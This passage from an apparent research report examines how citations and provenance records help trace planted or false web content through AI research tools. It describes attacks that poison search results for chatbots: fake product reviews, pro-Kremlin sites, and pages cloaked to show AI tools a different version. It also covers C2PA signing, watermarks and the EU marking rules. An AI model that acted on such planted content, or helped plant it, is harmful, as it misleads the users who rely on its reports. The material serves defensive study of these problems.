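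An instruction to rely only on claims with several independent sources worked better against the attack, cutting the target's wins from 20% to 8.8%. When there was no attack, it also cut correct choices from 100% to 86%, mostly because the tool made no choice. A better provenance record would have to show whether sources are truly independent. Luo and colleagues suggest using links between publishers, page histories and the dates when a claim first appeared.

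The simulated web had only 360 genuine pages and a basic search engine, so Luo and colleagues present the results as evidence that the attack is possible, not as an estimate of how often it would work on a real product.

### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed planted material on the live web and followed it into a commercial deep research product. Outside research, at least one public demonstration has done this with chatbots. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer-protection investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

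The best-known suspected political campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that CEPA describes as built to infect AI models. CEPA's *Russian Propaganda Infects AI Chatbots* cites a count of 150 sites in 46 languages by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to questions about them. Others doubt that the campaign is so effective, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asked whether the alarm was a moral panic.

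Newer measurements also differ. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a test of how AI models respond to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of its articles. Miller, who co-wrote the study, writes in *AI Manipulation* that they collected 3,000 answers from five models and that 16.6% met their standard for supporting or amplifying the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, adds that 31% of the answers used the claims without naming their origin and 52% rebutted them.

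The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that the researchers asked leading questions and that the results don't show that Russia designed the pages for AI models. The first objection matters more, because most people don't ask about claims from an obscure propaganda site. The second is fair but matters little to a reader, since a false page does the same harm whether or not its author had chatbots in mind.

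A month later, NPR and NewsGuard got more reassuring results when they asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", although some AI summaries in search results warranted more caution.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, got much worse results in October by choosing topics that Kremlin-aligned sites covered but mainstream outlets hardly did. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, including answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it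 and Claude in 28%, or about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's.

These studies used different models and questions, so their percentages don't show a trend. The most likely reason for the wide range is that models do much better when reliable pages about a claim exist.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state media had reported that it had, but GDI says this was false. In one answer, Mistral said yes and named Russia's defence ministry as the source. Claude also attributed the claim to the ministry, but added that it had found reports only from Russian state media and no independent confirmation.

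A strict citation requirement would have favoured the wrong answer here, because Mistral could link to a page for its "yes", while news organisations rarely report that a village has not changed hands. Similarly, no page is likely to state that an invented fitness tracker doesn't exist. The requirement needs to let a tool report that it searched and found no independent source. Claude's answer also shows the value of naming a source in the sentence itself, because a reader who never opens links can still see who made the claim.

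GDI also tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the claims about as often either way, in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers. Claude may have found the same claims on other sites, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from the list.

### Finding the page and correcting the reports

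Citations are more useful once somebody suspects a planted page. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a network of 1,985 accounts that publish promotional articles for paying clients on three Chinese platforms. They compared the network's pages with those cited by nine AI search engines from the United States and China. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve belonged to the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. They couldn't have made this comparison if the answers had lacked citations.

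Tang and colleagues conclude that defenders need information about accounts and platforms as well as the text of individual pages. Defenders can start with the pages an AI answer cites. *GEO-Flag* (2026) describes a system that extracts the links from an AI answer and flags pages optimised for AI search. Honest businesses optimise their pages too, so a flag is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that a page is false.

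The same links could help a company correct its mistakes. Suppose an investigator discovers that a page misstates a drug's safe dose, and a research tool has cited that page in 400 reports. The company can search its stored reports for the page's address, warn the users, block the page and offer each user a new report. Without citations or a record of what the tool read, the company would have to search for every possible wording of the false dose, and it still couldn't tell which reports had got it from that page.

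This only works if the company keeps the reports and can contact the users. Saved copies of the cited pages would also help, because an attacker can remove the falsehood once it has spread. Luo and colleagues warn that a site could show one version of a page to AI tools and another to people, so anyone checking the citation would find nothing wrong. They suggest fetching cited pages again from an independent location and comparing the two versions.

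A planted page can change what a tool searches for next, and the final report may cite only the genuine pages the tool found afterwards. A company would catch more of these cases with an internal log of everything the tool read than with the visible citations, and it can keep such a log without showing readers any links. Visible citations mainly help people outside the company, such as journalists, forum moderators and other researchers. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used.

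No published study seems to have measured how many misleading reports a company could correct by tracing citations, or how quickly. Tracing can't begin until someone notices the falsehood, and by then users may have acted on it or other AI tools may have cited the reports. Tracing may also lead only to an anonymous account, whose owner can open another.

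## What happens to the citations after the text leaves the tool

A company can trace a planted page through its reports only while the reports keep their citations. A citation requirement controls what the tool writes, but not what people and other programs do with the text afterwards.

### How citations get lost

Much of the loss is accidental. When a user pastes a report into a plain-text message, the hyperlinks vanish and only the linked words remain. If the user doesn't copy the reference list at the end, a numbered citation leaves a stray "14" in the sentence. People who repeat a finding in a meeting rarely read out a web address.

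Software loses citations too. Anthropic's citation feature returns the source locations as data alongside the text, so an app that displays only the text discards them. A chat assistant asked to shorten a report may leave out the links unless the request mentions them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* found that even in research agents built to cite, components dropped citations from well-sourced material as they passed it along. That study measured losses inside the tools, and there is much less evidence about what happens when people summarise the finished reports with another model.

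Removing citations on purpose is just as easy. A user can delete the links or ask a second model to rewrite the text without them. A user can also avoid citations from the start by running an openly downloadable model that doesn't require them.

Suppose a councillor asks a research tool about road safety, and the tool cites page 31 of the city's traffic report. The councillor has a chat assistant condense the answer for a newsletter, and a resident reads the newsletter and posts about it.

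| | Research report | Newsletter | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Injury crashes at the 14 junctions with new signals fell from 50 to 39 (22%) between 2023 and 2025. | According to the city's traffic report, new signals cut injury crashes by 22%. | New traffic lights cut crashes by a fifth! |
| Link | Page 31 of the traffic report | None | None |
| Source named in words | No | Yes | No |
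| Details that survive | Number of junctions, type of crash, counts and dates | Type of crash | None |
| How to check it | Open the link | Find the traffic report and search it | Work out which city and which lights |

The claim changed along with its sourcing. The traffic report recorded 11 fewer crashes, and the newsletter credited the signals, although the drop could have other causes. Adding the original link to the resident's post would misattribute the claim, because page 31 doesn't support the new wording. So anyone who restores a lost citation also has to check the current sentence against the source.

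The only useful thing left in the newsletter was the source's name, which was part of the sentence itself. A name survives plain-text copying, and anyone who wants to remove it has to edit the sentence. A developer could set a tool to name its sources this way for the few claims that matter most to the user's decision. Doing this for all 40 citations in a long report would make it tedious to read.

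### When a copy becomes a source

If the councillor puts the newsletter online, another research tool may find it and cite it for the 22% fall. The link would work and the page would support the sentence, so the citation would pass the usual checks. But the reader would be one step further from the traffic report and would no longer see that the figure covers only 14 junctions.

If three websites publish versions of the same AI-written report, a tool may treat them as three sources that agree, even if nobody planted them to mislead it. Wikipedia editors have long known a human version of this problem, which they call citogenesis. A journalist copies an unsourced statement from Wikipedia, and an editor later cites the journalist's article as the source for that statement.

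In their survey of attacks on research agents, Luo and colleagues list the handover of a finished report as one of five points where a system relies on something that can't be fully trusted. The recipient may be another AI agent, which can treat the report's conclusions as established. The survey is about security, but an agent can accept an honest mistake in the same way.

A tool that finds the 22% figure in the newsletter should look for the traffic report and cite that, which is easy because the newsletter names it. If the tool had only the resident's post, it would have to guess where the figure came from. A lost citation therefore makes the figure harder to trace for both the next tool and the next reader.

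### Signed provenance records

Some developers hope to keep information about a text's origin attached to it. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a program writes a set of statements about a file, signs them with a digital key and binds them to the file. Other software can then check the signature.

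These statements usually describe who or what made the file and how it was edited. They apply to the file as a whole and don't list the evidence for each claim. A developer could add such a list, which would bring the signed file closer to the provenance records that supporters of traceable AI want.

Unlike photographs and videos, plain text has no obvious place to put this extra data. The *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports three methods from the current version of the standard: putting the data in a web page's code, in a comment or header of a structured text file, or, for plain text, in invisible characters.

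The invisible method relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character. Unicode includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally choose between forms of the preceding character and don't appear on screen. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the software can turn each byte of the signed record into one invisible character. To check the text later, the software ignores those characters and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the visible words. It then compares this hash with the one in the signed record.

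The developer documentation *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text* explains that the method is meant to let the record survive copying and pasting. The library also has a function that removes the record without changing the visible text. The documentation repeats C2PA's advice to use the method only where no other will work.

Another problem is that the record suits whole documents, but people mostly pass on single claims. A user who copies one sentence from a report will either leave the invisible characters behind or copy them with words that no longer match the hash.

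Unicode specialists also object to C2PA's scheme. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee that maintains Unicode that the scheme uses valid characters in a way the standard doesn't allow. Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several earlier attempts to hide information in text, and the committee's advisers warn that such characters can interfere with search and display. Constable and Hadley acknowledge that C2PA's design should avoid most of that interference. But software that cleans up irregular characters in pasted text could still delete the record, even if no one means to hide the text's origin.

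### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows which key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since. It does not certify that the statements in the record are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, similarly write that trust in signed content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. If a research tool links a claim to the wrong page and then signs the report, the signature proves only that the wrong link came from that tool.

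A signature can still expose changes made after the tool signs the text. Suppose the salesperson promoting Fund F01 gets a balanced report from a research tool, deletes the sentence about the fund's 18% fall and sends the rest to the client as the tool's work. The text would no longer match its signed record, and the client's software could warn about the change. But the salesperson could also remove the record, or ask the tool for a one-sided summary, which would carry a valid signature.

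The standard also has security flaws. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 and concluded that C2PA does not meet its own security goals. The researchers could replace the timestamp on a signed image without the checking software detecting the change. In another case, someone had used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

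Golaszewski and colleagues' published examples are images, but the problems with timestamps and revoked certificates come from the signing system, so they should affect text too. Signatures can also expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, though the file had not changed. That would be a serious weakness for research reports, which people may need to verify years after publication. The researchers think the flaws can be fixed, and C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3.

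Even a secure record is easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it. C2PA also lets developers store the record in an outside repository, and recommends this for formats that can't hold it. A reader with a stripped copy then needs a way to find the matching entry.

For images, Young and colleagues suggest an invisible watermark containing an identification number for the record. Text watermarks, which are patterns in word choice that software can detect, are much less dependable. Paraphrasing can remove them, and short passages contain too few words for reliable detection.

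### Exact links and saved copies

Simpler tools do more to connect a claim with its evidence. Most current browsers support links that jump to a particular passage and highlight it. The link contains the words to look for, so a reader can search for the quotation even if the page moves. If the publisher edits the passage, the page opens without the highlight, which hints that the text has changed.

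An archived copy shows what the page contained on a particular date, if the reader trusts the archive. But archives sometimes remove copies at the owner's request, so a company that needs reliable evidence should keep its own copies.

| Method | What a reader can learn from it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Who signed the text and whether it has changed since | Someone removes it, copies part of the text or takes a screenshot |
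| Text watermark | Whether a particular AI system probably wrote the text | Someone paraphrases the text, or the text is too short |
| Link to an exact passage | Which words to compare with the claim | Someone copies the text without the link, or the page changes |
| Archived copy | What the page contained on the date of the copy | Someone removes the link, or the archive deletes the copy |
| Source named in the sentence | Where to start looking | Someone rewrites the sentence |

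Exact links and archived copies make it easier to check a claim against its source, and signatures and watermarks indicate where the text came from, but none of these methods proves that the source supports the claim. Anyone who edits or rewrites the text can also remove all of them.

### What AI-marking laws require

The European Union now requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and a reader might expect this to prevent some of the stripping. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

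This duty concerns who or what produced the text. An AI-written report needs the mark whether it has 40 excellent citations or none, so a company could comply fully even if its tool invented every source.

The technical details follow a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code adds no obligations beyond the Act, but companies can use it to show that they comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out how it treats text:

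| Type of text | Marking under the code |
|---|---|
| Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark |
| Other text, such as a chat answer | An invisible watermark only |
| Text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) | None |

Under the code, most social media posts therefore need no mark. Because text watermarks are less reliable, the code lets companies restrict detection for chat answers to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, so an ordinary reader may have no way to check for the mark.

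For text in files, the code in practice depends on C2PA, a standard that Golaszewski and colleagues advise policymakers not to rely on yet. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's requirement for signed metadata. The code also has companies forbid users from deliberately removing the metadata, but a ban in the terms of service won't stop someone who wants to mislead.

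The rules treat AI summaries and paraphrases as new AI content. When the councillor's chat assistant condenses the road safety answer, the company behind the assistant may have to mark the summary, but it doesn't have to keep the link to page 31. Output that passes only between machines is exempt, so the notes that components of a research agent send each other don't need to be marked.

Businesses and public bodies that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it. They may leave out the label only if someone has reviewed the substance of the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission mentions checking facts and making sure that sources are trustworthy as part of editorial control, which is the closest these rules come to requiring evidence. But a publisher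 that does this work and takes responsibility for the text doesn't have to show readers its sources. The Act doesn't apply to people who post in a personal capacity.

AI marks could still help with recirculated text. A research tool that detects a mark on the councillor's newsletter could treat the page as a lead rather than as independent confirmation of the 22% figure. This would work only on pages that still have their marks, and a propagandist would remove them.

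### Does removing the citations cost the misuser anything?

Citations are easy to remove, and no technical method or law reliably prevents it. A citation requirement therefore seems to fail as a safeguard against people who want to mislead, though they may gain little by removing citations, because text without sources should persuade fewer people.

In its provenance tracing proposal, Forethought suggests that distrust of unsourced AI text could push developers to make their systems easier to audit. By extension, the same distrust could put pressure on users. A propagandist would have to either keep the citations, which readers can check, or delete them and try to persuade readers with text they have learned to distrust.

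The proposed system would also recover some lost sources. It would break documents into individual claims, follow any citations, and estimate the probable source of claims that have none. It would also look for claims that cite each other in a circle, which would help with citogenesis. For the resident's post about traffic lights, it might find the city report and show that the figure covers 14 junctions, without needing the resident's cooperation.

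Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building this, though it warns that errors could accumulate when the system uses unreliable models repeatedly. Cost is also a limit. Forethought estimates that a related idea, AI-written notes that add context to misleading posts, would cost roughly 1 to 10 cents per post. That is cheap for a post with thousands of readers but expensive if each reader has to pay separately.

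The argument about trust depends on how often honest text keeps its citations. Suppose half of all claims are true. In one case, 90% of true claims reach readers with a source, and liars attach a plausible source to 30% of false ones. In the other, writers attach sources at the same rates, but copying and summarising remove nine out of ten citations before anyone reads them.

| | Citations survive | Nine in ten are lost |
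|---|---|---|
| True claims that arrive with a source | 90% | 9% |
| False claims that arrive with a source | 30% | 3% |
| Chance that a claim with a source is true | 75% | 75% |
| Chance that a claim without a source is true | 12.5% | 48% |

Suppose citations usually stay with the text when it is copied, and only 10 of 80 unsourced claims are true (12.5%). A reader then has good reason to doubt a claim with no source. Now suppose citations are usually lost in copying, and 91 of 188 unsourced claims are true (48%). A missing source is then almost no evidence against a claim, because most true claims lack one too. Someone who deletes citations on purpose therefore loses almost no credibility, since readers can't distinguish the deletion from accidental loss.

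A citation that reaches the reader is equally useful whether or not readers have reason to distrust uncited text, so an honest writer gains by keeping citations in either case. The argument against misuse needs a penalty for hiding sources, which is less dependable because it requires readers to distrust uncited text.

Media marking has the same problem. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) observes that people will keep removing signed metadata unless whoever checks the content treats missing metadata as suspicious. This requires nearly all content, honest or not, to have metadata. It also assumes a stable, centralised environment without hostile parties. Social media fits that description poorly, and a safeguard against misuse should expect hostile parties.

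Readers must also notice that the sources are missing and care about it. In the trials described earlier, adding links to AI answers barely raised trust, which suggests that most people care only slightly. If removing links has a similarly small effect, a person who deletes them loses very little of readers' trust. However, the participants in those trials were judging answers from well-known products and might have judged an anonymous post more harshly.

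Readers also need an alternative source. They can easily ignore an unsourced claim about a drug when a quick search finds a well-sourced page. But if the only reports of an event come from one side in a war, a reader who rejects them is left with no information.

A strong norm against unsourced claims would also hurt some honest people. A patient who describes a side effect has nothing to cite, and a whistleblower may have to protect a source. Young and colleagues worry about a similar effect in photography, where people might dismiss genuine pictures for lacking a signed record. Readers could make exceptions for first-hand accounts, but people can lie about having been there.

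Forethought doesn't expect most people to seek out provenance tools. It suggests building them into platforms people already use, or giving them to experts whose work informs everyone else. It compares the second approach to weather satellites, which improve forecasts for many people who never look at the data.

### Readers who already demand sources

Some institutions already refuse or penalise badly sourced text, so they show what the argument needs in practice.

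Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires American intelligence analysts to cite the reporting on which their main judgements depend and to describe anything that affects its quality, such as whether a source had direct access to the information or a reason to distort it. A rule that required only citations would accept a link to an unreliable source without comment. An analyst would gain nothing by removing the sources from a draft, since reviewers could send it back.

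The protection weakens once an assessment leaves the agencies. Officials who publish a declassified version often have to leave out the sources to protect them. The public then can't tell whether a source is missing for security or because the evidence was thin.

Wikipedia publicly applies a norm close to Forethought's. Its verifiability policy requires an inline citation for any statement that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. An editor may delete an unsourced statement without proving it false, and anyone who restores it must supply a reliable source. If a propagandist pastes in text stripped of its citations, other editors can remove it for that reason.

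Wikipedia's sourcing policy depends on volunteers noticing unsourced statements, and some of these stay in articles for years with a "citation needed" tag. The site has a separate policy on neutrality, because a set of well-sourced facts can still be one-sided. Wikipedia's footnotes, like any others, get lost when people copy an article's text elsewhere.

Courts and academic journals both expect references, but they differ in how well they check them. Expecting references does little good unless someone also has a reason to look them up. A lawyer who cites no authority for a disputed legal point will probably lose it, so removing the citations is rarely an option. If the lawyer cites a false authority, the opposing side has a strong reason to look it up, and the judge can impose a penalty, though fake cases still get through. Peer reviewers gain little from checking a reference list, which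 may be why journals kept most of the untraceable references in the preprints that Zhao and colleagues examined.

Developers can also make research tools check for evidence, without having to change the habits of millions of people. A tool could give little weight to a factual claim on a page that offers no evidence, and look for the original text before repeating the claim. If many tools did this, text stripped of its citations would be less likely to reach their users. Developers would need to apply the rule with some flexibility, since in Luo's tests, telling the tool to rely only on claims with several independent sources also made it miss some correct answers.

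The intelligence agencies, Wikipedia and the courts can all reject a text or punish its author, and the agencies and courts know the author's name. People who want to mislead can usually choose a different audience. A propagandist whose unsourced paragraph is removed from Wikipedia within an hour can post it on a social network, where so few people cite sources that the missing links look normal.
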